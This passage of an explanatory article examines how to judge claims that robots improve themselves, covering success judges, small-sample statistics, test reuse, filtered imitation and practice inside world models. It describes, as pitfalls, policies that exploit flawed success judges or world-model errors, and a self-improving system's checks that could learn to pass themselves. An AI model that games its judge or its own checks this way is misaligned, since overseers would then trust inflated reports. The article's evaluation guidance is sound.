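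Bousmalis and colleagues ran a smaller experiment to isolate the effect of the self-collected data. They trained two models with 364 million parameters each, about a third of the size of the main model. Both trained on the same stacking and building tasks and the same 500 demonstrations from four new tasks: lifting an apple, a banana and a peach, and stacking a blue object on a green one. One model also trained on recordings that earlier, specialised versions of RoboCat had made of the four new tasks, and it did better than the other on all four.

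This compares J(P(L₀; A)) with J(P(L₀)), where A is the self-collected recordings, and it supports the claim that RoboCat's data helped a later learner. It doesn't compare those recordings with an equal number of extra human demonstrations, so it leaves open whether they helped because of their quality or only their quantity. PLD's results on filtered imitation suggest that quantity can be a poor substitute for quality.

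The self-collected data were also very uneven across tasks. The robots recorded 8,117 successes and 6,058 failures at lifting the apple, but only 195 successes and 2,171 failures at lifting the strawberry. For an inverted pyramid, in which two objects have to balance on a third, they recorded 1,081 successes and 11,155 failures. Hindsight relabelling made the failures usable, but a task with few successes still yields few examples of how to do the intended task. The small experiment did not include the strawberry or the pyramid.

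Bousmalis and colleagues also compared the final generalist's performance with that of the specialised policies that had collected the data, and found that the generalist was as good or better in most cases. But the generalist had also trained on human demonstrations and millions of other episodes, so its advantage can't be attributed to the specialists' recordings.

### Who decided that an attempt succeeded?

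Each J in these comparisons depends on someone or something counting successes. When a robot practises, a success judge already does this counting during training, so using the same judge for the final test saves effort. Reusing it is risky because training pushes the policy towards whatever the judge accepts, including failures it wrongly counts as successes.

A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose the true success rate is p and the judge accepts a share f of the failures, while never rejecting a success. The measured success rate is then

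p + (1 − p)f

If the arm grasps the mug in 60% of attempts and the judge wrongly accepts one failure in ten, the measured success rate is 64%. Now imagine that training teaches the arm to wedge the mug against the table edge, which the judge usually mistakes for a grasp, so that the judge accepts half of the failures. The measured rate would rise by 16 percentage points to 80%, even though the true rate would still be 60%.

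A separate evaluator removes this error because the policy wasn't trained to satisfy it. Zhou and colleagues build this separation into their framework. The improving system may check its own candidate updates, but an independent evaluator, consisting of test tasks and a scoring rule, scores the finished versions. The improvement procedure can't read, train on or modify that evaluator. They also use it to assess any change to the system's own checking stage, which could otherwise learn to meet its own standard without the robot improving.

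RoboCat used learned reward models to sort the robots' attempts into successes and failures for training, but people counted the successes in the final evaluations behind its headline results. In Pinto and Gupta's grasping experiment, the success rate during collection depended on the same force sensor that had labelled the training data. The risk that the policy would exploit the sensor's errors was probably small, because a sensor that detects something between the fingers is hard to fool. The risk is greater with a learned model that judges success from camera images.

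In PLD, Xiao and colleagues trained a classifier for each real task on images of successes and failures, and kept adding examples it had wrongly accepted until it was right 99% of the time. This classifier supplied the reward during practice, but they don't say whether it or a person scored the 30 final trials.

Both collectors learned from the same kind of classifier, so if such a classifier also scored the trials, a flaw in it would probably inflate the PLD and RLPD scores alike, and the gap of 14 trials between them would remain. The comparison with human data is less secure, because people's demonstrations did not depend on the classifier. However, the typical failure was a gripper stuck in a corner, which a classifier is unlikely to mistake for a lifted cube. The ranking of the datasets is likely to be right, but some doubt remains because the paper does not report who or what scored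 the trials.

A person who counts successes can be biased too. An operator who knows which policy is new may score it more leniently, for example by counting a grasp as a success when the cube slips after two seconds. The remedy is to hide from the scorer which policy is running and to write down in advance what counts as a success.

### What 12 or 30 trials can show

Even with a perfect judge, luck can strongly affect the success rate measured over a handful of trials. An exact 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates for which a count at least as high as the observed one and a count at least as low would each have at least a 2.5% chance of occurring.

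For 30 successes in 30 trials, the upper end is 100%. The lower end is the rate p at which 30 successes in a row would happen 2.5% of the time:

p³⁰ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.884

A policy that fails more than one time in ten could therefore still get the perfect score. For a score of 16 in 30, the same calculation gives an interval from 34.3% to 71.7%.

The two intervals are far apart, so luck in the trials is a poor explanation for the difference between the PLD and RLPD policies. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this large would appear about once in 60,000 times if the 46 successes and 14 failures were divided at random between the two policies. The same test gives much weaker evidence of a difference between RLPD data, which led to 16 successes, and human data, which led to 10. A gap at least that large would appear 19% of the time by chance. The cube experiment therefore shows that PLD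 data were better than both RLPD and human data, but it doesn't show which of those two was better.

Smaller experiments often can't establish that even a large difference is real. In the SPIRAL experiment on robot self-improvement, the success rate doubled from 4 in 12 trials to 8 in 12. The exact confidence intervals run from 10% to 65% and from 35% to 90%, and Fisher's test gives a two-sided p of about 0.22, so two equally good policies would produce a gap at least that wide in more than a fifth of such experiments. The improvement may still be real, but 12 trials of each policy were too few to tell. If the true rates were one third and two thirds, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require somewhat more than 30 trials of each.

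RoboCat's evaluations typically used 100 episodes per task. If a policy succeeds in 80 of 100 episodes, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 71% to 87%. This is precise enough to detect a large gain, but not to rank policies that differ by a few percentage points.

These intervals treat the trained policy as fixed. If the team repeated the training with another random seed or another 200 recordings, the new policy might do better or worse, and the intervals don't account for that. Estimating this variation requires training and testing several policies on each dataset. In simulation, Xiao and colleagues drew four different sets of tasks for each level of coverage and averaged the results. On hardware, they tested one policy per dataset, as far as the paper describes. Bousmalis and colleagues acknowledge that RoboCat's figures come from single training runs, because repeating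 them would have kept robots constantly busy with evaluation.

The intervals also apply only to the test conditions, which can affect the results more than the policy does. *Takeaways from DeepMind's RoboCat Paper* (2023), a commentary by a robotics researcher, cites an example from the RoboCat paper's appendix. A RoboCat model fitted gears onto a peg board 38% of the time when the board could slide around, and 64% of the time when researchers fixed it to the centre of the workspace. They had not retrained the model or given it real data with a fixed board. If a team had tested last month's policy with the board loose and this month's with the board fixed, it could have reported a gain of 26 percentage points even if the policy had not improved. Testing both policies on the same day, in alternating trials, protects against this mistake and against slow changes such as gripper wear.

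### Cheaper ways to compare policies

More trials on hardware mean more people to reset scenes and score attempts. Three approaches reduce that burden in different ways.

RoboArena ranks policies by blind comparison in pairs. An evaluator sets up a scene, runs two policies on the same instruction without knowing which is which, and records which did better. Evaluators in different laboratories can choose their own tasks, because each judgment concerns only two policies in one scene. A hard scene is hard for both. To turn many such judgments into a ranking, a common method gives each policy a strength s and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends on the difference:

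P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

A policy whose strength is 1 higher than another's wins about 73% of the time. Fitting the strengths to all the results puts two policies on a common scale even if they were never compared directly, as long as comparisons with other policies link them.

Comparison in pairs uses more of what happens in a trial than a count of successes. If both policies drop the mug but one nearly succeeded, the evaluator can prefer that one. With 20 comparisons that have a clear winner, 15 wins for the same policy are enough to reach the usual 5% threshold. But a ranking is relative. The best of ten policies may still drop every third mug, and a policy can rise in the ranking by being quicker while becoming rougher. A ranking of matched learners is useful for deciding whether new data are better for training than old data, but somebody still has to measure how often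 the robot fails, and how, to decide whether it is fit to work near people.

AutoEval automates most of the testing. Researchers submit a policy to a queue, and a real robot runs the trials around the clock, with automatic success detection and automatic resets between trials. This makes hundreds of trials practical, but the results again depend on how accurately success is judged. If the success detector used in testing shares training data or blind spots with the one used during practice, a policy that has learned to exploit the errors of one may well exploit those of the other. People can check for this by scoring a random sample of the trials themselves, especially after each new round of practice, since a detector that accurately identified the old policy's failures may miss the new policy's.

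Automatic resets also limit testing to tasks the robot can undo. RoboCat automated many of the resets but not the final scoring, which saved labour and kept the evaluation independent.

Sequential testing, the approach behind AnyRank, saves trials by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. A valid sequential test allows for repeated looks at the data from the start. If a team instead runs a conventional test at the 5% level five times as the results come in, and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%.

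A simple sequential test runs the old and new policies in pairs from the same starting position and ignores every pair in which both succeed or both fail. The team starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 whenever the new policy wins and by 0.5 whenever it loses. If the policies are equally good, each is equally likely to win a remaining pair, so the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The team can therefore check the score after every pair and conclude that the new policy is better once the score reaches 20, without raising the risk of a false alarm above 5%.

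Eight wins in a row are enough, because 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. If Xiao and colleagues had run the PLD and RLPD policies in pairs, the PLD policy would have won 14 of the 30 pairs and lost none, and the test would have stopped after about 17 pairs. The test saves the most trials when the difference is clear, as it is here. When two policies are nearly equal, the stake can rise and fall without reaching a result, so the team has to set a maximum number of trials and accept that the test may end in a draw.

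### Why a test wears out

A test becomes less fair each time somebody uses it to make a choice, even if nobody cheats and no policy trains on it. Suppose a team has ten versions of a policy, all with a true success rate of 70%, and gives each one 25 trials. By luck alone, the best score will be about 83% on average. If the team keeps that version and reports its score, the report will show a gain of 13 points that doesn't exist.

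A second set of trials exposes the error, because a version that came out ahead by luck is no more likely than the others to be lucky again. RoboCat's researchers ran such a second set when they adapted the model to new real-world tasks. They tested versions saved every 5,000 training steps on 25 episodes each, then measured the best one's final performance on 100 new episodes.

In every round, a self-improving robot applies an update gate, a rule that uses a test result to decide whether the newly trained version replaces the current one. If every test uses the same 25 starting positions, the gate will gradually select versions that happen to do well from those positions. If practice achieves nothing for 20 rounds, a gate with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 64% chance of accepting at least one update that brings no improvement. Adjusting the gate's threshold for the number of rounds reduces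 this risk but requires more trials per round.

It is also easy to train a physical robot on its own test by accident. Developers can keep a software benchmark out of the training data, but a robot may be tested with the same table, mug and lighting that it practises with. Bousmalis and colleagues produced RoboCat's self-collected training data by running extensive evaluations of each new version and saving the episodes for the next round of training. This saved robot time, but the later version then had training data from the same tasks and objects used to judge it. Randomised starting positions reduced the problem. Tasks kept out of the generalist's training altogether, such as putting fruit in a bowl, provide cleaner evidence.

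One response is to keep adding new test tasks. Zhou and colleagues point out that scores from before and after such a change no longer measure the same thing, so evaluators must either rerun earlier versions on the extended test or compare all versions on a fixed subset. Rerunning earlier versions gives better evidence and also cancels out changes in the hardware, but it requires more testing with every version kept. A fixed subset requires less testing, but it loses its value faster than the rest of the test because every decision reuses it. For a robot that updates daily, a reasonable compromise is to use the fixed subset for routine decisions and keep a separate set of objects and scenes for occasional checks, whose results never influence what the robot trains on next.

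## What does a single round of improvement show, and what do later rounds add?

Most published results on self-improving robots include only one before-and-after comparison, partly because further rounds take a lot of time and labor. In the shorts-folding experiment described below, a round consists of up to 100 attempts with time limits of two to four minutes, and a person resets the scene every time. A round can take most of a working day, and each new version of the model then has to be tested separately.

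Comparing scores before and after one round of improvement can't show whether another round would raise the score further. Finding out whether the gains grow or shrink takes at least three scores, which give two gains to compare. Under Zhou and colleagues' definition, a robot improves itself recursively only if its improvement becomes more effective over successive rounds.

### Other explanations for a gain

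After a round of practice, the new policy has usually trained for more steps than the old one, and those extra steps might have improved the old policy just as much without new data. The control is therefore a copy of the old policy trained for the same number of extra steps on the data it already had. In *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024) instead train every policy from scratch until it stops improving.

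More data can also help regardless of who collected it, so the control is a matched learner trained on at least as much other data, such as the extra human demonstrations in Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues' block-pushing experiments.

Large gains are easy to get from a weak starting policy. In *SARM2*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to fold shorts that start out flat. Plain imitation of human demonstrations succeeded in 1 trial out of 12, and the policy after three rounds of practice succeeded in all 12. But reinforcement learning on the same demonstrations, before any practice, had already succeeded in 7 out of 12, so more than half of the apparent gain came from making better use of the demonstrations. Chen, Zheng and colleagues control for this by measuring the effect of practice from the best policy that the existing data can produce.

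When a team picks the best-scoring of several saved versions, luck inflates the score unless the team runs fresh trials on the chosen version. The same happens when a team runs five rounds of self-improvement and reports the best one. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), which provides a checklist for claims of self-improvement, counts test tasks as separate only if nobody has used them to accept changes or to pick versions, rounds or training settings.

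Finally, a robot that practises with one mug may get better only at handling that mug. Testing it on tasks it never practised checks for this. *The Trinity* (2026) reports scores on both practised and unseen benchmarks for a self-improving system that works mostly on tasks other than robotics. Over four rounds, its average rose from 39.1 to 73.2 on the practised benchmarks and from 42.1 to 64.1 on the unseen ones. The two sets contain different kinds of benchmark, so the gains are only roughly comparable, but reporting only the practised tasks would have overstated the improvement.

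A control lineage can address several of these problems at once. It is a second series of versions that goes through the same number of rounds, with the same robot time, training steps and tests, but without the component under study. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on agents that store reusable skills, calls a gain self-improvement only when it is measured against such a lineage. Control lineages are rare on real robots because they roughly double the robot time, training and testing that each round requires.

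### A simple model of shrinking gains

Filtered imitation is simple enough to analyse on paper. The following model is an idealised illustration, not an experimental result.

Suppose that a policy has several strategies for grasping a mug and picks one at random each time. It uses strategy i with probability wᵢ, and that strategy succeeds with probability qᵢ. The average success rate is

E(q) = Σ wᵢqᵢ

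Discarding the failures changes the mix. Among the attempts that remain, the share that used strategy i is

wᵢ′ = wᵢqᵢ / E(q)

If the next policy copies these shares exactly, its average success rate is

Σ wᵢ′qᵢ = Σ wᵢqᵢ² / E(q) = E(q²) / E(q)

Subtracting the old average gives the gain from one round:

E(q²)/E(q) − E(q) = [E(q²) − E(q)²] / E(q) = Var(q) / E(q)

The variance Var(q) measures how much success rates differ among the policy's strategies. The whole gain comes from these differences. Copying successes shifts the policy towards its better strategies, which leaves less and less difference to exploit.

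If the policy uses two strategies equally often, one with a success rate of 0.9 and the other with 0.3, the average success rate is 0.60 and the variance is 0.09, so the gain from the first round is 0.09/0.60 = 0.15.

| Round | Share of attempts using the better strategy | Average success | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 0.60 | |
| 1 | 75% | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 96% | 0.88 | 0.04 |

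Success approaches 0.90, the rate of the better strategy, and can't exceed it. Extrapolating the first round's 15-point gain to the next two rounds would give a success rate of 105% after the third. In this model, a large first gain mainly indicates that the starting policy was inconsistent.

A third strategy that always works would make no difference if the policy never tried it, because its share would start at zero, and multiplying zero by a success rate leaves it at zero in every round. A strategy that the policy uses once in 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of not appearing in a batch of 100. If it doesn't appear, a policy that copies only that batch will lose it.

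Gains can also grow for a while without any change in how the robot learns, so growing gains alone don't show that the learning procedure has improved. If the policy starts out using the better strategy in only 5% of attempts, its success rate goes from 0.33 to 0.38, 0.49, 0.65 and 0.79, with gains of 5, 11, 16 and 13 points. After three rounds, the robot would seem to be getting better at improving itself, although it had followed the same procedure each time.

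The model assumes a perfect success judge, exact copying and unlimited attempts. Since a variance is never negative, success in the model never falls. When a real policy gets worse between rounds, the cause must be something the model leaves out, such as copying errors, too few recordings, or luck in the test.

### Filtered imitation over two to four rounds

Mirchandani and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether copying successes works in practice, collecting data autonomously for more than 100 hours and running over 10,000 real-world trials. They wanted to study a useful task, such as folding laundry, but had to simplify the task repeatedly before a robot could practise it alone.

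The researchers first simplified the laundry task to folding a single sock. A policy trained on 250 demonstrations succeeded about 30% of the time, but a classifier trained to recognise a folded sock was wrong in about 15% of cases. They then tried hanging an oven mitt on a hook, where success is easy to detect. About once in 100 attempts, the mitt fell out of reach or got stuck under the hook, so they attached a string that the robot could use to pull it back. Even with the policy unchanged, the success rate fell over several hundred attempts in a day and recovered after the mitt had lain still for several hours, probably because handling had gradually deformed the mitt. A team that tested one policy in the evening and a new one the next morning could have mistaken the mitt's recovery for a better policy.

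The main experiments used rigid objects. A real robot had to hang a roll of tape on a hook and fit a plastic nut on a peg. Five simulated tasks involved a square nut, a soup can, a book, bowls and a mug. The researchers trained a policy on a few human demonstrations, let it collect successful attempts, and trained a new policy from scratch on an equal mixture of human and robot data. They tested each policy in 100 trials on the real robot or 200 in simulation.

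One round typically raised the success rate by 10 to 20 percentage points, but sometimes it added nothing. Training on more data the robot collected itself didn't reliably help. On the tape task, a policy trained on 20 demonstrations succeeded 44% of the time. Adding 40 of the robot's own successes raised this to 55%, but with 320 it was below 50%. A policy trained on 50 demonstrations and no robot-collected data succeeded 80% of the time.

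More demonstrations beat robot data in five of the seven tasks, all except the plastic nut and the mug. With 50 demonstrations and the larger set of robot data, the policy fitted the nut 64% of the time, compared with 53% for 100 demonstrations alone. For the mug, it succeeded 82.5% of the time with robot data and 79% with more demonstrations. Both gaps are small enough to be chance, so robot data did at least about as well as more demonstrations on these two tasks, which is better than the paper's overall conclusion suggests.

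They then ran further rounds on five of the tasks. In each round, they replaced the previous batch of robot data with attempts by the newest policy and kept the human demonstrations. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Task and number of demonstrations | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tape, 20 (real robot) | 44 | 55 | 50 | | |
| Plastic nut, 50 (real robot) | 47 | 57 | 46 | | |
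| Square nut, 10 | 15.5 | 17 | 13 | 21 | 18.5 |
| Square nut, 50 | 44.5 | 38.5 | 36 | 35 | 35 |
| Soup can, 2 | 16.5 | 45.5 | 60 | 78 | |
| Soup can, 5 | 54.5 | 84 | 82.5 | 82 | |
| Book, 2 | 40.5 | 40 | 37.5 | 44 | |
| Book, 5 | 51.5 | 64 | 74.3 | 72 | |

Only the soup can task with two demonstrations improved in every round. It gained 29, 14.5 and 18 points, with no steady trend, and ended well above the 54.5% reached with five demonstrations and no practice. With five demonstrations, the same task made all of its gain in the first round, and its score then fell slightly.

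On the real robot, neither task gained anything from the second round. Together, the two policies succeeded in 91 of 200 trials at the start, 112 after one round and 96 after two. Luck alone would produce a difference as large as the first-round gain just under 5% of the time, and one as large as the second-round drop about 13% of the time. There is reasonable evidence that the first round helped, but not enough to conclude that the second did harm.

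In the square nut task, over the rounds with 50 demonstrations, the robot became more reliable at moving the nut but succeeded less often overall. The difficult part is fitting the nut over the peg, where small differences in movement matter. Mirchandani and colleagues suspect that repeated copying made those movements less consistent.

Part of the plateau may come from always drawing half of the training data from the original demonstrations, which partly ties the policy to its starting mix of strategies. In the model above, if people demonstrated both strategies equally often, success would level off at about 71% instead of 90%. However, changing the share of demonstrations to a quarter or three quarters made almost no difference after one round, so the fixed share is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

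### Demonstrations from the places where the robot failed

In a further experiment on the tape and square nut tasks, the researchers asked a person for a complete demonstration from the starting position of each failed attempt. These demonstrations improved the policies more than an equal number from random starting positions, although the advantage narrowed on the square nut task as the number of demonstrations grew. When the robot itself collected more successes near the same positions, its data were no more useful than data from random positions.

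The person started each demonstration from where the failed attempt had begun, not from where the robot went wrong. The demonstrations therefore didn't cover the awkward positions a robot reaches halfway through a failure, which human takeovers do cover. The experiment shows the value of choosing the right starting positions, but it probably understates what a well-timed correction can add.

Other ways of getting more from the robot's attempts had little effect. Giving more weight to unfamiliar situations produced inconsistent results. Using reinforcement learning to train on failures as well as successes worked no better than copying only the successes, perhaps because there was too little data to learn the value of actions from camera images.

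Giving the robot a roll of tape of a different colour did look promising. The researchers collected 50 attempts in which the old policy succeeded with the new roll. Adding these to 50 demonstrations with the original roll raised success on the new one from 27% to 51%. The robot still had to succeed sometimes for this to work, but its successes now included a roll that was missing from the demonstrations. People had to change the roll, so the robot did not improve entirely on its own.

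### Do larger pretrained models escape this?

The study is limited mostly to policies that copy their own successes on a single task, with no large-scale pretraining. A robot foundation model may start with more strategies and better recoveries, so there would be more behaviors to select from during practice.

Pretraining doesn't remove the weakness of filtered imitation, though. When Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained model π0 on its own successes, it did much worse than when they used the same amount of human data. Foundation models that practise have done better with methods that score actions or deliberately collect recoveries. The finding that copying successes brings modest gains probably still holds, but the broader conclusion that autonomous practice is a poor use of effort doesn't apply to all current methods.

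A large model faces the same practical obstacles, since it still needs reliable resets and a reliable success judge. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that expanding data collection without dependable infrastructure may only add repetitive, mislabelled or dangerous data.

### Three rounds from a pretrained model

Chen, Zheng and colleagues start with π0.5, a pretrained VLA, and train a two-armed robot on two long tasks: folding shorts, and tilting a small whiteboard and wiping it clean. Their training method, SPIRAL, freezes the VLA after it has been fine-tuned on demonstrations and trains a small network to add corrections to its actions. The rewards come from SARM2, a model that estimates at each moment how much of the task remains.

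People prepared SARM2 for this by dividing about 100 early attempts into segments and labelling each segment as fast progress, slow progress, adjustment or a mistake. This took two to three hours. After that, the loop needed no new labels, but a person still reset the scene and supervised for safety.

The researchers ran three rounds with each of three rewards, always starting from the same policy. For one reward, a person recorded only success or failure at the end of each attempt. Another came from Robometer, an existing general-purpose reward model that they had fine-tuned on the same labelled attempts. The table gives successes out of all trials.

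| Task | Before practice | Success or failure only | Robometer | SARM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorts, starting flat | 7/12 | 7/12 | 10/12 | 12/12 |
| Shorts, starting crumpled | 4/12 | 2/12 | 5/12 | 8/12 |
| Whiteboard | 10/20 | 11/20 | 13/20 | 18/20 |

Chen, Zheng and colleagues attribute the fall from 4 to 2 successes on the crumpled shorts to the length of the task. Flattening the cloth takes about three minutes, and the movements that helped can't be identified from a single score at the end, so training also reinforced bad ones. This explanation is plausible, but with 12 trials, luck could account for both that fall and the rise to 8 with SARM2. The gap between 8 and 2 after equal practice is stronger evidence that the reward mattered, since a gap that wide would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The clearest gain from practice is on the whiteboard, where successes rose from 10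 to 18, a rise that would occur by chance about 1.4% of the time.

According to the paper, success rose in every round with SARM2 and levelled off with Robometer. These trials can't show whether the gains with SARM2 grew or shrank, because one extra success in 12 raises the success rate by 8 percentage points, and scores on the flat shorts reached the maximum, which would hide any further improvement. The loop also stops once success passes a chosen threshold, so it tends to end before a plateau would show.

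The three rewards are good controls for each other, so the experiment shows that a detailed reward makes practice more productive than a crude one. It is less certain how much of the gain over the starting policy came from the robot's own attempts, because the experiment did not include a policy trained for three more rounds on the demonstrations alone.

### Nine updates in simulation

*Self-Improving Loops for Visual Robotic Planning* (Luo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer series of rounds, using a method it introduces called SILVR. A video model generates a short video of the robot doing the task, and a second model predicts which actions would turn each frame into the next. The robot carries out those actions, and both models then train on the successful attempts.

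The researchers trained the initial models on demonstrations of eight simulated tasks, then ran SILVR on twelve others, with 30 attempts per task in each round. They repeated the experiment three times. Average success over the twelve tasks rose from 14.7% to 27.7% after the first update. After the next eight updates, it was 33.5, 43.5, 44.2, 51.1, 51.5, 52.0, 52.9 and 53.1%.

The first update added 13 points, and the first five together added about 36. The last four together added only 2, less than the typical variation between the three repetitions, so they may have added nothing. The fourth update added less than one point and the fifth almost seven, so a team that stopped after four might have declared a plateau too soon. Most of the gain in *The Trinity* also came early, with the first of four rounds accounting for over 70% of the total on both practised and unseen benchmarks.

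SILVR also tests whether extra training alone explains the gains. In simulation, training on all attempts, including failures, brought only marginal improvement, so selecting the successes mattered. But on a real arm that pushed cups of a given colour, success kept rising without any filtering. The video model may have learned what the scene looks like and how objects move in it, which failed attempts also show. The real-arm gains also depended on combining SILVR with a large video model trained on internet footage. Without that model, performance stalled or got worse.

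Results varied widely between tasks. The success rate for closing a door rose from 36% to 86%. The robot closed a drawer only once in its first 90 attempts but eventually succeeded 31% of the time. Its success rate for pressing a button behind a wall started at 0% and stayed there through all nine updates, as the model of filtered imitation predicts for a strategy that a policy never tries. Luo, Zeng and colleagues suspect that the overall plateau has a related cause. They think the robot settles into one way of doing each task and then collects more of the same experience.

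They also ran the loop from much worse demonstrations, in which 70% of the actions were random. Performance overall kept improving, and some tasks, including the button task, did better than with expert demonstrations. Nine updates from the expert data had produced no successes on the button task. Its first successes came when the loop started from different data, which people had chosen.

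## How far do results from simulation hold on real robots?

The researchers ran the nine SILVR updates three times, using nearly 10,000 simulated attempts in total. At one minute per attempt, including resets, a single robot arm would need almost seven days of continuous work to do the same. Simulation makes experiments of this size practical, but the scores come from a simulator that only approximates a robot. How well they predict performance on a real robot depends on the kind of simulator and on how long the policy has trained in it.

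### Simulators, world models and hardware

A physics simulator computes motion from equations for forces, friction and contact. Every attempt can start from an exact reset, many copies can run in parallel, and the program tracks the position of every object, so it can detect success without a camera. Much of the work comes before the first trial, when people build the scene and supply the objects' shapes and weights. Errors come from effects that nobody modelled, such as the gradual softening of the oven mitt that Mirchandani and colleagues' robot repeatedly hung on a hook.

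A world model learns from recordings instead. Those discussed here are mostly video models, which take recent camera images and a series of robot actions and generate the images that should follow. If the recordings include enough towels, nobody has to measure physical properties such as a towel's stiffness. Trials in a world model take computing time, and the amount varies widely between models. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *RISE* that the video model they chose generates 25 time steps in under two seconds, while another takes more than ten minutes. World models tend to make inaccurate predictions about events that are rare in their recordings. These events are often failures, because most robot recordings are successful demonstrations.

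A hardware trial includes all the physics, but only for one robot in one room on one day.

| | Physics simulator | Learned world model | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a trial | Computing time, once people have built the scene | Computing time, once robots have collected recordings | Robot time, resets, supervision and wear |
| What it leaves out | Effects that nobody modelled | Events that are rare in the recordings | Conditions outside the test, such as other rooms |
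| Claims it can support | One learning procedure beats another in this simulator | One policy is probably better than another, if hardware tests have confirmed similar rankings | This policy succeeds at about this rate in these conditions |

Simulators are particularly useful for comparing learning procedures, because researchers can repeat a training run from several random starts, which few teams have the resources to do on hardware. Researchers can also stage collisions that would be too dangerous with a real person nearby. But they can't treat a 90% success rate in a simulator as an estimate of the success rate on a robot until somebody has checked how the two relate.

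### Imagined practice, step by step

RISE is a method for practising inside a world model. Yang and colleagues start with the pretrained VLA π0.5. For each task, they collect real recordings of human demonstrations, the robot's own successes and failures, and human corrections. The policy first trains on these recordings, much as in Recap, the method of Amin and colleagues, and then practises in the world model.

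The system picks a moment from the recordings, and the policy proposes a short series of actions. A video model, which Yang and colleagues call the dynamics model, generates the camera images those actions should produce.

A second network, the value model V, estimates from each image how far the task has progressed. It first learns to predict how much of a demonstration has elapsed, so an image from halfway through scores about 0.5. This training makes V insensitive to small errors, because a near miss can look almost like a grasp. The team therefore adds a second objective, in which successful attempts end with a reward of +1 and failed ones with −1, and training passes these values back to earlier moments.

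*Estimating which actions were better.* The advantage of a series of H actions is the average predicted score over the next H steps, minus the score at the start:

A = (1/H) · [V(ôₜ₊₁) + … + V(ôₜ₊H)] − V(oₜ)

Here o is a recorded observation and ô is an imagined one. Suppose the gripper is approaching a mug and the current score is 0.40. If the predicted scores over four steps are 0.42, 0.46, 0.50 and 0.54, they average 0.48 and the advantage is +0.08. If the fingers slip instead and the scores are 0.41, 0.40, 0.34 and 0.29, the average is 0.36 and the advantage is −0.04.

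RISE trains its policy on each proposed series of actions, with the advantage of that series as an extra input, much as Recap does with its favourable tag. On the real robot, the policy always receives the highest advantage as that input. Unlike Recap, which can only grade actions a robot has carried out, RISE can also grade actions that no robot has tried.

The video model can start another prediction from the images it generated, but only for two predictions in a row, because errors accumulate. If each prediction had a 95% chance of being accurate enough, two in a row would both be accurate about 90% of the time, and 20 in a row only about 36% of the time. RISE can stop early because its value model scores partial progress, so the video model doesn't have to predict the whole task.

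Yang and colleagues tested the policies on a real two-armed robot:

| Training | Sorting bricks on a moving conveyor | Packing a backpack | Closing a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| With human corrections | 15% | 50% | 40% |
| Recap | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| RISE | 85% | 85% | 95% |

Recap is the fairest comparison because it started from the same model and used the same recordings. The gap between the two policies' results is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much imagined practice added. But neither policy made new attempts on the robot during this stage, so the experiment doesn't show whether another week of real practice would have helped more.

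All the success rates are multiples of 5%, which would fit 20 trials per task. With that many trials, a gap as large as the one between RISE and Recap on the brick task would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The size of the gain on that task is also uncertain, because the full method succeeded 70% of the time in a separate set of experiments, rather than 85%.

In those experiments, all on brick sorting, most of the gain came from practising in situations that were not in the recordings. The policy succeeded 35% of the time without imagined practice, 40% when it could try new actions from recorded moments, and 70% when it could also continue from imagined moments. Real data was still essential. In one comparison, success fell from 50% to 5% when the share of recordings in the training data dropped from 60% to 10%.

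RISE replaces robot time with a lot of computing time. Training the dynamics model on general robot data took 16 high-end graphics processors about a week. Fine-tuning it for the test tasks took eight processors another three days, and training the value model took about a day. This computation doesn't slow the robot down afterwards, because the robot runs only the policy.

### Refitting the world model on new attempts

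RISE trains its world model before the imagined practice starts. As the policy changes, it may reach situations that the recordings don't cover, where the world model's predictions may be poor. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by returning to the robot in every round.

The team used five kinds of task, including stacking blocks, scooping peanuts and wiping a whiteboard. In each of two rounds, the robot made 50 real attempts at each kind, and people marked every attempt as a success or failure. The team then fine-tuned a pretrained video model on these attempts and ran the policy inside it to produce 500 imagined attempts per task. A vision-language model, fine-tuned on the first round's labels, judged which of these succeeded. The team then trained the policy by filtered imitation on the real and imagined successes. Over both rounds, the robot made 500 real attempts and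 the video model produced 5,000 imagined ones.

Training the world model on the robot's real attempts helped because they included failures. Guo and colleagues took 50 recorded interactions, 30 successful and 20 failed, replayed the same actions in the world model, and compared the outcomes. A world model fine-tuned only on expert demonstrations showed success in 11 of the 20 failures. After training on the robot's own attempts as well, it showed success in only one of them, but it failed to reproduce four of the 30 successes, up from two.

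Filtering makes such optimism especially harmful, because a failure that the model shows as a success goes into the training data. If a policy succeeds in half of its real interactions and the judge makes no errors of its own, the error rates above imply that about 37% of the successes generated by the demonstration-only model would be failures in reality, compared with about 5% for the refitted model. These percentages are rough because they are based on 20 failures.

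Success on the real robot rose by 39.2 percentage points over the starting policy. Guo and colleagues credit 11.6 of those points to the imagined attempts, so most of the improvement, about 28 points, came from the robot's real attempts. On the hardest task, drawing a circle, performance fell when the team halved the number of imagined attempts, and also when it removed the real attempts from the policy's training.

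### How a policy comes to exploit prediction errors

A policy that practises inside a world model gets better at whatever the model rewards, including actions that succeed only because the model is wrong. Suppose the model's depth predictions are slightly off, so that a gripper closing a few millimetres in front of a mug's handle appears to hold it. Closing early saves time, so training favours it. The success rate inside the model rises, while the real robot starts to miss the handle.

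Even small errors can cause the effect, because picking the action that looks best out of many favours actions the model happens to overrate. If a score from hardware trials is inflated, a fresh set of trials exposes it, but repeating imagined trials in the same world model may not, because the model can make the same mistake every time.

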